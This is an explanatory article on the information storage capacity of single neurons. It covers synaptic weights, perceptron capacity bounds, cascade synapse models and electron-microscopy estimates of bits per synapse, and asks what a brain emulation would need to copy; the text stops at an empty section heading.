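# How much information a single neuron stores, and whether a brain emulation must copy more than synaptic weights

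## Neurons, synaptic weights and internal state

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends signals of its own. The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, and most neuroscientists attribute its memories to changes in the strength of synapses, the junctions between neurons. How much information a single neuron can store, and whether some of it is stored outside the synapses, are open questions. They matter for brain emulation, the proposal to build a computer model of a brain that works the same way internally as the original, because its builders must know which physical properties of each neuron to measure and copy. A sufficiently detailed map of the wiring might be enough if memories depend only on synaptic strengths, but it would miss part of them if they also depend on ion channels or on chemical marks on DNA.

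### How a neuron receives, combines and sends signals

A neuron receives most signals through its dendrites, the branches that lead into the cell body, and sends its own signals to other cells along a long fibre called the axon. One neuron affects another through a junction called a synapse. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions whose heads grow as the synapse strengthens.

At rest, the inside of a neuron is electrically negative relative to the outside, typically by 40 to 80 millivolts (mV, thousandths of a volt). The voltage arises because charged atoms, chiefly potassium and sodium, have different concentrations on the two sides of the cell membrane and cross it at different rates through protein pores called ion channels. If incoming signals raise the voltage to a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, in which the voltage rises sharply and falls back within about a millisecond.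 A stronger input produces more spikes per second but does not change their size. Byrne's *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, a chapter of an online neuroscience textbook, compares firing a spike to lighting a fuse, which burns no brighter if the match is hotter and, once lit, burns to the end.

When a spike reaches the end of an axon, calcium flows in and triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the next cell, briefly changing that cell's voltage. Neuroscience Online's *Synaptic Transmission in a Simple Reflex Circuit* describes these steps in the knee-jerk reflex, in which sensory neurons that detect a muscle's stretch drive the motor neuron that contracts it. One spike in one sensory neuron raises the motor neuron's voltage by only about 1 mV, which is unlikely to make it fire. But the membrane holds charge for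 a while, so two spikes in quick succession add up to about 2 mV, as do simultaneous spikes from two sensory neurons. Inhibitory synapses lower the voltage. To a first approximation, the neuron fires when a running total of its inputs crosses a threshold.

### Synaptic weights and memory

The weight of a synapse is how strongly an arriving signal affects the receiving neuron. A synapse that produces a 2 mV response has twice the weight of one that produces 1 mV. The weight depends on how much transmitter the sending neuron releases and how many receptors the receiving neuron has at the synapse.

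Synaptic weights change constantly. In *Synaptic Plasticity*, Byrne describes a synapse at which a second spike, 20 milliseconds after the first, produces a response twice as large because calcium from the first spike has not yet cleared. At another synapse, a second spike after 200 milliseconds produces a smaller response, often because the terminal has run short of transmitter. A rapid burst of spikes can strengthen a synapse for minutes. These changes are all too brief to explain memories that last a year.

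Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in synaptic weight that follows intense stimulation, or well-timed activity in both the sending and receiving cells. In its most studied form, it depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel that a magnesium ion normally plugs. Calcium enters only if transmitter has bound to the receptor and the receiving cell's voltage is already high enough to expel the magnesium. The calcium then sets off reactions that, among other things, insert more receptors of another kind, so the next signal has a larger effect. The change is quick and confined to the active synapses among the thousands on the cell. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, cite a demonstration of LTP that persisted for at least a year.

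A mechanism that links events in memory would need exactly these properties. This is largely why the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that learning modifies synapses came to dominate the field. On this view, the engram (the physical trace of a memory) is a particular pattern of synaptic strengths across a network, as *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* puts it.

Abraham and colleagues weigh the hypothesis that synaptic weights store memories against four tests. First, learning should change weights detectably, and it does in many tasks. Second, preventing the change should prevent learning, and most of the supporting evidence is of this sort. Third, reversing the change should erase the memory. In one experiment, researchers trained animals to fear the stimulation of an auditory pathway by pairing it with foot shocks. Weakening the pathway's synapses abolished the fear response,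 and strengthening them restored it. This result is ambiguous, because a memory stored elsewhere might also become unreachable when the pathway leading to it is too weak. Fourth, imposing the same weights on an untrained animal should give it the memory, but Abraham and colleagues find very little evidence for this.

They conclude that nobody has proved that memories are stored at synapses. They also find little evidence that any other mechanism is sufficient on its own for long-term storage, especially in mammals. This gap in the evidence is a problem for brain emulation, because a model that copied only the wiring and the weights would amount to the fourth test on a much larger scale.

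### Bits, entropy and storage capacity

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Choosing among four takes 2 bits, among eight 3 bits, and among N equally likely alternatives log₂N bits. When some alternatives are more likely than others, the average is the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of alternative i.

If a synapse has four possible strengths and all are equally common, its entropy is 2 bits. If half of such synapses have the lowest strength, a quarter the next lowest, and an eighth each of the other two, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. It is lower because an observer who guesses "lowest" is right half the time instead of a quarter, and so learns less on average from measuring the strength.

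Storage capacity is the most information that a process can write into a system and later read out. A synapse with four possible strengths can store at most 2 bits, and only if the cell can set each strength reliably and the four have distinguishable effects on later signals. If noise makes the two weaker strengths indistinguishable, and likewise the two stronger ones, the capacity drops to 1 bit. A much-discussed estimate from electron microscopy, 4.7 bits per synapse, is calculated the same way from about 26 distinguishable strengths. Byrne gives 10,000 as a round figure for one neuron's connections. At 2 bits each, 10,000 synapses would hold 20,000 bits, provided that every weight can vary independently.

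In *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, Timme and Lapish (2018) value these measures partly because they apply to many kinds of data without assumptions about the data's structure. Because the measures are so general, a number of bits doesn't show what the information is about or whether the animal ever uses it.

### Storing, transmitting and computing

Discussions of a neuron's "information" often confuse how much information the neuron stores, how quickly it transmits information and how complex its computations are. Storage is measured in bits, and transmission in bits per second. A neuron can transmit information at a high rate while storing almost none.

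Researchers can estimate an information rate by cutting a recording of spikes into short time bins, marking each bin 1 for a spike or 0 for no spike, and applying the entropy formula to the resulting patterns. *Entropy of Neuronal Spike Patterns* describes this procedure. The result is an upper limit, because some of the variation is noise. Another method calculates the information in an average spike from the rise and fall of the firing rate, then multiplies it by the average number of spikes per second. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* applies this method to the retina's output during five minutes of flickering light.

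Information transmission rates differ widely even between similar cells. A light-sensing cell in the eye of a large blowfly transmits about 1,000 bits per second in daylight, compared with just over 200 in a fruit fly, according to *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*. These figures don't measure how much information the cell still holds a minute later.

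A whole person's rate of output also sets no upper limit on memory, since people can remember a great deal that they never express. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts human throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather at least a billion bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) illustrates the measure with typing, where the rate follows from the number of characters per second and the entropy of the text. At 10 bits per second, a person would put out roughly 300 million bits in a year without sleep.

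A neuron's computational complexity is the complexity of the rule that turns its inputs into its output. A cell that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold follows a simple rule, however many bits its weights hold. The rule is more complex if the cell's response depends on the order and position of its inputs, even if experience never changes that rule. Researchers often measure this complexity by the size of the model needed to reproduce the cell's behaviour, which is easily confused with the amount of information the cell stores. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay on brain emulation, estimates that a simple digital neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters and takes up 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. Many of those parameters may be the same in every neuron of a given type, so the memory needed to run the model can overstate how much one cell has stored from an animal's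 experience.

### Internal state and how long it lasts

A neuron's internal state is everything in it that affects its future behaviour, given its future inputs. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, wrote the idea down compactly in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time t, I is the input, f is the rule that updates the state, and g is the rule that turns the state into output O. The state x includes the synaptic weights and everything else in the cell that affects what it does next. If two neurons match in every measured property but respond differently to the same input, the cause is either noise or hidden state, meaning state the experimenter did not measure.

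The candidate carriers of state last for very different lengths of time.

| Carrier | Effect on the neuron | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane voltage | Sets how close the cell is to firing | About 1 millisecond for a spike, 20 for a fast synaptic response |
| Leftover calcium and depleted transmitter at a synapse | Strengthen or weaken the next signal | Tens of milliseconds to minutes |
| Slow chemical signalling inside the cell | Opens or closes ion channels | Tens of seconds to many minutes |
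| Synapse size and number of receptors | Set the weight of one synapse | Hours to at least a year |
| Number and type of ion channels | Set intrinsic excitability, or how readily the cell fires for a given input | Hours to years |
| Epigenetic marks (chemical changes to DNA or its packaging) | Alter which genes are active | Hours to years |

The entries in the table interact. According to Neuroscience Online, the signals behind a slow synaptic response can reach the cell nucleus and change gene activity, so an event lasting seconds can leave a much longer trace. LTP also comes in stages, and for the first few hours it needs no new proteins. LTP that lasts for days depends on proteins that the cell makes from existing RNA, and LTP that lasts for weeks or longer seems to need newly active genes as well.

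Epigenetic marks are involved in this last stage, which makes a new weight permanent. Abraham and colleagues report that drugs blocking one group of enzymes that act on DNA's packaging can turn short-lived LTP into the long-lasting kind in isolated tissue, and that blocking the enzymes that attach methyl groups to DNA inhibits LTP. These findings don't show whether the marks themselves store any part of the memory.

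### Emulation, simulation and three standards of success

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

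Zanichelli and colleagues also list minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, including an accurate map of connections. They treat the model's faithfulness to the original as a separate quantity to measure.

A model can safely omit fine detail only if the larger scale behaves independently of it, a condition that the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap calls scale separation. Computers meet this condition, so software can reproduce another machine's logic operations without tracking the currents in its circuits. Predicting turbulent flow, however, requires modelling the small scale too. The roadmap's levels of brain emulation differ in how much fine detail they include. A model of spiking neurons includes firing and the changing state of synapses. Successively more detailed levels add ion channels and voltages, then the concentrations of metabolites and transmitters, then proteins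 and gene activity.

How much biological detail a model needs depends on what counts as success. The most lenient standard is behaviour typical of the species, including a normal capacity to learn. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic in this way, because researchers will have to pool data from many animals. A stricter standard is to reproduce the memories and dispositions of one individual. Under the roadmap's criteria, such an emulation should resemble the original brain more than any other and retain most of its memories and skills, and someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it.

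The strictest standard for an emulation is to reproduce the exact course of one brain's activity, spike by spike. According to the roadmap, any model is unlikely to meet this standard for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in the starting state grow until the model's activity no longer matches the original's. The roadmap suggests a less strict standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise and the original could have produced the model's activity.

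Whether a model needs the original value of a state variable depends on what the model is meant to reproduce. To reproduce an exact course of activity, it needs the voltage of every neuron at the starting moment. To reproduce an individual's long-term memories, it can start from any ordinary voltage, because a memory that lasts for years cannot depend on a quantity that changes within milliseconds. The model must still correctly simulate how voltage and calcium change, or its neurons will respond wrongly from the first second, but it does not need their measured values from the original brain.

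Typical synaptic weights, drawn from many brains, might be enough to reproduce species-typical behaviour, but reproducing one animal's memories requires that animal's own weights if the synaptic hypothesis is right. Ion channel numbers need individual measurement only if an animal's history has set them in ways that cannot be predicted from cell type and visible structure. Epigenetic marks may matter even if they store no memories, because an emulation with the right weights and the wrong marks could recall its past correctly but then learn or forget at the wrong rate.

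## Theory: how much a neuron could store

A neuron may not be able to learn or recall as many bits as its synaptic strengths could represent. Theorists estimate how much it could learn by studying simplified models of neurons. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, their estimates range from about six memories to tens of thousands of bits, depending mostly on what they assume about the task, the learning rule and noise.

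### The limit of two bits per weight

The simplest model is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and "no" otherwise. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, describes how to train it on examples whose correct outputs are known. After each wrong output, every weight shifts slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, and the training repeats the examples until all the outputs are right. If any set of weights can produce all the right outputs, this procedure finds one in a finite number of steps.

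The standard test of capacity uses P random input patterns, each with a yes-or-no answer set by a coin toss. The answers are independent, so each takes exactly 1 bit to store. The neuron stores only these answers. It cannot reproduce a pattern, and it gives a pattern's answer only when that pattern arrives again.

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the 2^P possible lists of answers a perceptron with N weights can produce. Treat each pattern as a point in a space of N dimensions. The weights define a flat surface through the origin, with the "yes" points on one side and the "no" points on the other. Now add a new point. Every list that the perceptron could already produce is compatible with at least one answer for the new point. It is compatible with both if the surface can pass exactly through the point, since a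 tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the surface through a point uses up one dimension, so the count C obeys

C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1)

If the points have no special alignment, the solution is

C(P, N) = 2 × Σ (P−1 choose k), for k from 0 to N−1

With 2 weights and 3 patterns, the perceptron can produce 6 of the 8 possible lists. With 4 patterns it can produce 8 of 16. The chance of success is always one half at P = 2N, and for large N it drops steeply as P passes that point. By the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a neuron with 10,000 weights has a 99.8% chance of being able to learn 19,600 random answers and a 0.3% chance of being able to learn 20,400. Its capacity is therefore about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes.

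The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 by a different method. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the possible settings form the surface of a sphere. Each pattern rules out the half of the sphere that gives the wrong answer. Gardner calculated the typical size of the region that remains after P patterns and found that it shrinks to zero at P = 2N. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, adds that this region is convex, so it has no separate pockets where a search could get stuck, and good learning algorithms can reach the limit.

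Gardner's method can also allow for noise by requiring the total to clear the threshold by a margin κ, measured in units of the total's typical size. The number of patterns per weight then becomes

α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, for t from −κ to ∞

where φ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With no margin this gives 2. With κ = 1 it gives about 0.52, which leaves 5,200 bits for 10,000 synapses.

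### Coarse weights, fixed signs and simple learning rules

The limit of 2 bits assumes weights of unlimited precision that can be positive or negative. A weight with only two values can hold 1 bit at most. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, calculated that such weights can store about 0.83 random patterns each. N two-valued weights have 2^N settings, and each pattern rules out about half of those that remain, so on average one setting is left after N patterns. But rare sets of patterns that leave very many settings inflate this average, and usually no setting is left by that point. Krauth and Mézard used a method from statistical physics that falls short of a proof, but their result agrees with later rigorous bounds, which *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* puts at about 0.833 and 0.847.

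Real synapses also have fixed signs. An excitatory synapse can weaken to zero, but learning does not make it inhibitory. *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit of 1 bit per weight for neurons with fixed-sign synapses, if half the inputs are active and half the answers are "yes". At this limit, half of the weights are exactly zero.

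*Optimal information storage and the distribution of synaptic weights* (Brunel 2004) found that the share of these silent synapses rises further if the neuron must answer reliably. The predicted weights agreed well with measurements from Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. The fit suggested that one Purkinje cell can learn up to 40,000 associations, or 5 kilobytes. The cell has well over 100,000 inputs, so this is less than half a bit per input. The estimate assumes that the cell works at its maximum capacity, and the match in weights is only indirect evidence of that.

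These limits all assume the best possible learning rule, and simple rules do much worse. In one mathematical version of Hebb's rule, each memory adds a small positive or negative amount to a weight, depending on whether the two neurons it connects are in the same state. Krauth and Mézard cite a capacity of about 0.14 bits per weight for a pattern-recall network trained with this rule.

| Weights | Learning rule | Limit, bits per weight | Bits for 10,000 synapses |
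|---|---|---|---|
| Any value | Best possible | 2 | 20,000 |
| Zero or positive | Best possible | 1 | 10,000 |
| Two values | Best possible | 0.83 | 8,300 |
| Any value | Hebb's rule | 0.14 | 1,400 |
| Two values | Hebb's rule, keeping only each weight's sign | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Allowing each weight infinitely many values instead of two raises the best limit only from 0.83 bits to 2. A yes-or-no answer depends on which side of the threshold the total falls, so small changes to a weight usually alter none of the learned answers. *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* estimates that the number of useful bits in a weight typically grows with the logarithm of the number of connections. Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* that most of the benefit of finer weights comes from the first few bits. If a neuron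 resembles a perceptron, an emulation that measured each weight to a few bits might therefore preserve most of what the neuron had learned.

Counting functions instead of memories gives a far larger number. *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) defines capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions a network can compute as its weights vary. This is an upper bound on what the network can store from its training. For one perceptron with N binary inputs, it is roughly N² bits, or 100 million bits for 10,000 inputs. But each function specifies an output for all 2^10,000 possible input patterns. An animal encounters almost none of these patterns, and noise would hide the differences between most of the functions.

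### How new memories overwrite old ones

A perceptron can be trained on the same examples as often as necessary, but an animal may experience an event only once, and later events then change the same synapses. Memory models of the 1980s seemed to work well under these conditions, and could store a number of memories proportional to the number of synapses. However, their weights could grow without limit, so an old memory's trace never shrank and only the interference from other memories increased.

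Fusi says the problem emerged in the early 1990s, when the physicist Daniel Amit led a project to build such a network in an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store practically nothing. Amit and Fusi traced the failure to the limits on strength that any physical synapse has.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that each of N synapses is either strong or weak. Every new memory calls for a random half of them to be strong and the rest to be weak, and a synapse in the wrong state switches with probability q. Right after storage, the correlation between the weights and the memory's pattern is q. Each later memory removes a fraction q of what remains, and chance agreement between unrelated patterns adds noise of about 1/√N. After t more memories, the signal-to-noise ratio is

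SNR(t) = √N × q(1 − q)^t

The memory becomes unreadable when this ratio falls below about 1. With 10,000 synapses and q = 0.5, the ratio starts at 50 and the memory survives about six later ones. Slower synapses keep memories longer, but even at the best value, q ≈ 0.027, a memory survives only about 36 later ones. At that value the ratio starts at only 2.7, so a slightly inaccurate cue might not retrieve even a fresh memory.

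In general, the lifetime grows with the logarithm of N for fast synapses and with √N for slow ones. According to Fusi, a synapse that passes through m strengths between its limits can store at most about m² times as many memories, but the growth with N remains logarithmic. The calculation assumes an ideal observer who can read every synapse, which lengthens the estimated lifetime. It also assumes that every memory is random and never rehearsed, which shortens it.

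### State that does not show in a synapse's strength

In 2005, Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed that a synapse could be easy to change at some times and resistant at others. In their cascade model, a synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of internal levels. A synapse that has just switched is at the top level, where an opposing event almost always reverses it. If a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, its strength stays the same but it may move down a level, where reversal is less likely. If each level halves the chance of reversal, a synapse ten levels down is reversed by about one opposing event in a thousand. Two synapses with the same strength can therefore respond very differently to the next event.

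Memories in the cascade model fade as 1/t instead of exponentially. The initial signal and the lifetime both grow with √N, which combines the advantages of fast and slow synapses. A mixed population of simple synapses, each with its own fixed q, scales the same way, although its memory traces are weaker. The values of q would still be internal state that can't be inferred from the synaptic strengths, but they need not depend on the animal's experience.

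Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, which appeared in a journal the following year, lengthened memory much further by letting fast and slow processes influence each other. They compare a synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength, and the other levels are hidden variables, which might represent chemical processes. The model works as follows:

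1. An event that strengthens the synapse pours liquid into the first beaker, and one that weakens it removes liquid.
2. Liquid flows through the tubes until neighbouring levels match, so the change gradually spreads down the row.
3. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube half as wide, so the later levels change ever more slowly.
4. The slow beakers also feed back into the first one. A brief run of opposing events changes the strength, but the liquid further along then pulls it back toward its earlier value.

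If uₖ is the level in beaker k, Cₖ is the beaker's size and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next beaker, the levels follow

Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

A memory's trace in the first beaker then fades in proportion to 1/√t, which is about the slowest power-law decay possible when synaptic strengths are limited. A synapse's present strength is the sum of its past changes, each shrunk according to its age, and with any slower decay the variance of that sum would grow far too large.

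For a synapse with m variables, the longest timescale is about 2^(2m+1) memories. At one new memory a minute, that is about 4 years with 10 variables and about 64 years with 12. The lifetime of a memory grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, N. In the human brain, which Benna and Fusi take to have 10^14 synapses, memories could last nearly ten million times longer than in earlier models.

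Benna and Fusi also simulated strengthening one synapse 5 times and weakening it once, and strengthening another 50 times and weakening it twice. The two then had about the same strength, but the weakening lasted in the first and soon wore off in the second. Measuring strength alone would miss this difference. Experiments on real synapses have found similar resistance to weakening after a long series of strengthening events.

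The hidden variables can hold much more information than the strength. In one version of the model with 12 variables, the first has 35 possible levels and the number falls steadily to 2 for the last. Describing all 12 takes up to about 46 bits, of which the strength accounts for about 5. An emulation that copied the strength but set every hidden variable to its resting value could recall the animal's memories at first, but liquid would then flow out of the first beaker and the memories would fade far too soon. In this model, memories last partly because of the hidden variables, which a map of weights would leave out.

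In 2013, Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli proved a more general result that shows why long memory needs many internal states. For N two-valued synapses with M internal states each, memory lifetime cannot exceed roughly √N × M. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) notes that existing models fall short of this limit.

These results depend on memories being random and unrelated, and on a close balance between synaptic strengthening and weakening. Benna and Fusi report that performance drops sharply if the balance fails. But real experience is full of related events. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) tested the model on artificial agents learning by trial and error, where successive changes are related, and found that it still reduced forgetting.

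The brain could also protect memories in other ways. If only a small fraction f of neurons is active in each memory, some learning rules change only a fraction f² of the synapses. Fusi calculates that with extremely sparse activity, even two-valued synapses can store a number of memories that grows almost as the square of the number of neurons. However, each memory then contains less information, and activity this sparse is plausible only within small local circuits. Benna and Fusi suggest that the slow variables could be synapses in other brain areas instead of processes inside the same synapse, with replayed activity carrying memories from the hippocampus to the cortex. In that case, a complete map of weights might include the slow variables.

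Benna and Fusi propose testing the model by strengthening and weakening a synapse in random order about 1,000 times and measuring how long its strength stays correlated with earlier values. If the model is right, the correlation should fall in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time.

### Where an input lands on a branching neuron

A perceptron adds all its inputs in one place, so it makes no difference where a synapse sits. In many real neurons, inputs that arrive together on one dendritic branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Liquid State Machine with Dendritically Enhanced Readout for Low-power, Neuromorphic VLSI Implementations* (2014) gives a common model of such a cell:

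output = Σⱼ b(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ)

Each branch j adds up its weighted inputs xᵢⱼ and passes the total through a nonlinear function b. The cell body then adds up the branches' outputs. Moving a synapse to another branch can change the neuron's response even if the synapse's weight stays the same.

Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel concluded in 2001 that neurons may store much of their long-term information in this way, through the choice of which inputs connect to which branches. They estimated capacity by counting the different ways to wire a neuron. *Hardware-Amenable Structural Learning for Spike-based Pattern Classification* (2014) restates their formula for a neuron without branch effects, which has s identical synapses and d possible input fibres. The number of distinct wirings is

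(s + d − 1 choose s)

because only the number of synapses from each fibre matters. For a neuron with m branches of k synapses each, the same reasoning applies twice. A single branch has F = (k + d − 1 choose k) distinct wirings, and the whole neuron has

(F + m − 1 choose m)

For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 1,000 input fibres, the base-2 logarithm of the count is about 4,800 bits without branch effects. With 100 branches of 100 synapses each, it is about 47,300 bits, nearly ten times as many. The advantage disappears if all the synapses are on one branch, or if each has its own branch.

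These totals are upper bounds. Different wirings may produce the same output for every input the animal meets, and the count assumes that any fibre can reach any branch and that noise never hides the differences between wirings. The neuron would store this information by moving connections, so a learning rule that only changes weights could not store it.

Lauditi and colleagues studied a more realistic neuron, with excitatory weights that cannot be negative and a branch response fitted to recordings from the cortex. They trained a version with 999 synapses on 27 branches to match input patterns to randomly assigned yes-or-no answers. A neuron without branch effects can learn at most 1 pattern per synapse under the same sign restriction, and this one learned more. It also learned faster and made fewer errors when the researchers corrupted its inputs or weights. *Statistical physics of neural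 systems with non-additive dendritic coupling* (2015) similarly found greater capacity and resistance to noise in networks that recall whole patterns.

Lauditi and colleagues' trained neurons stored less than the theoretical maximum they calculated, especially when inhibition on the branches was strong. That maximum is an approximate upper bound for a neuron with infinitely many branches, and they do not know how much of the gap comes from the learning algorithm. The training also relied on a teaching signal that repeatedly corrected the neuron's errors. Purkinje cells may receive such a signal, but the evidence is weaker for neurons in the cortex.

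Two papers from 2026 examine what a simpler model of a neuron could miss. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained model neurons to recognise which inputs tended to be active together. Connections could move between branches during learning, and related inputs came to cluster on the same branch. Shuffling the learned connections made the neurons less accurate, although the branches still responded in the same nonlinear way. The shuffle disturbed more than the clusters, so the drop in accuracy does not show how much the clusters alone contributed.

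Dehghani (2026) shows in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* that a model without branches can fit a neuron well even when the branches matter. In a mathematical example, six inputs connect to two branches, and each branch responds only if all three of its inputs are active. A simple additive model captured 55% of the available information about the neuron's output when it used the individual inputs, but 99% when it used only a single combined signal at the cell body. The fit improved because combining the inputs had already discarded most of the detail that the simple model could not explain. A close match to recordings from the cell body is therefore weak evidence that an emulation can ignore where synapses sit. A sufficiently detailed wiring map shows these positions, unlike the hidden variables inside a synapse.

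Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov published a model in 2025 in which part of the memory lies in astrocytes, non-neuronal cells whose fine branches surround many synapses. Each branch responds to activity at a synapse and influences it in return, and signals pass between branches within the astrocyte. The strengths of the links between branches store memories, and the number of memories can grow faster than the number of neurons. This result depends on the assumption that learning can adjust the links precisely, which experiments have not established. If astrocytes do work this way, a map of neurons and their synapses would omit part of the memory even if it recorded every weight accurately.

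## Electron microscopy: how many strengths a synapse can have

How much a neuron can store in its weights depends partly on how many distinguishable strengths each synapse can have. Researchers estimate this number from synapse size, because larger synapses tend to be stronger and the strengths of hundreds of neighbouring synapses are hard to measure directly. The best-known estimate, from the rat hippocampus, is that a synapse can have 26 distinguishable sizes and so store 4.7 bits, but this counts some random variation as stored information. After a correction for noise, the same measurements support about 2.3 bits, and pairs of synapses in other brain regions suggest less.

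An electron microscope can resolve details a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. To reconstruct a piece of brain, researchers cut preserved tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice, and trace the axons and dendrites from one image to the next. The stacked outlines form a three-dimensional model, and software can use it to calculate the volume of each spine.

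### How pairs of synapses led to 26 sizes

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of tissue from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in forming new memories of facts and events. The block contained 449 synapses, 287 of them on spines that lay completely inside it.

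The group, based mainly at the Salk Institute in California and the University of Texas at Austin, used the volume of a spine's head as a stand-in for the strength of its synapse. Larger heads had a larger patch of the dense protein layer that holds the receptors, and they faced more packets of transmitter waiting for release. The length of the spine's neck was unrelated to the volume of its head.

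The group measured how precisely the brain sets a synapse's size by comparing synapses with the same history. An axon occasionally forms two synapses on one dendrite. Both receive the same spikes, and they are close enough to share much the same activity in the receiving cell. If activity determined size exactly, the two spines would be the same size, so any difference between them measures the imprecision. The block contained 10 such pairs, and tissue from two other rats supplied 7 more. The group excluded three spines that shared one axon terminal, because competition for transmitter may have affected their sizes.

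The calculation has four steps:

1. For each pair, divide the standard deviation of the two volumes by their mean. The median of this ratio, the coefficient of variation, was 0.083, and it was no higher for small spines than for large ones.
2. Find the range of sizes. The largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
3. Suppose that a synapse "aims" at one of several target sizes and misses by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 8.3%. Space the targets so that an observer who sees one spine picks the right target 69% of the time. Each target is then about 17% larger than the one before.
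4. Count how many targets fit into the range:

N = ln 60 / ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

Here 1.015 appears because 69% of a bell curve lies within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Specifying one of 26 equally likely sizes takes log₂26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

The close match within pairs was very unlikely to be luck. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 17 pairs drawn at random from the block would match as well only about once in 5,000 tries. The choice of a 69% threshold, a convention from experiments on perception, makes little difference to the estimate. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

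Such precision is surprising, because a spike often fails to release any transmitter. If each spike succeeds with probability p, the number of successes in n spikes has a coefficient of variation of √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing this to 0.083 takes

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

spikes. For p = 0.1, that is about 1,306 spikes, which take 22 minutes at one spike per second or 52 seconds at 25 per second. For p = 0.5, it is about 145. Bartol and colleagues infer that a synapse must average its activity over minutes before settling on a size. They suggest that an enzyme called CaMKII could do the averaging, since it accumulates the effects of calcium signals over minutes to hours. The real averaging time is probably longer, because the calculation includes only one of at least ten sources of randomness that they list.

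Random release also limits how quickly a neuron can use the information a synapse stores, because a single spike conveys very little about the synapse's exact strength, however precisely the brain has set it.

### A second analysis of the same block

Much the same group published a new method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They point out that the 2015 calculation fills the whole range with evenly spaced sizes, even where there are no spines, so one unusual spine can add many sizes that no synapse has. Including a very large spine from an earlier study of CA1 would have raised the old method's count from 26 sizes to 39.

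The new method sorts the spines by volume and puts the smallest into a bin. It keeps adding the next smallest until the variation between the first spine and the latest exceeds the median variation within pairs. Then it starts a new bin. Samavat and colleagues applied it to 288 spines and the 10 pairs from the original block. The median variation within pairs was 0.12, and the spines filled 24 bins. Adding the very large spine raises the count only to 25.

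If the 24 bins were equally full, the entropy would be log₂24 ≈ 4.59 bits. The fullest bin held 36 spines and others held far fewer, so the actual entropy was 4.1 bits. Samavat and colleagues present these two numbers as upper and lower bounds on what a synapse can store.

The increase in variation from 0.083 to 0.12 may come mostly from a change of formula. The 2024 paper calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of values. For two values, this gives a result √2 times larger than dividing by the number of values, and 0.083 × √2 is 0.117. Under the newer formula, a variation of 0.12 means that the larger spine in a typical pair has about 18% more volume than the smaller one.

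Ten pairs from one rat are a small sample. Samavat and colleagues estimate a standard error of 0.046 for the variation of 0.12 and 5.4 for the 24 sizes.

### How much information survives the noise

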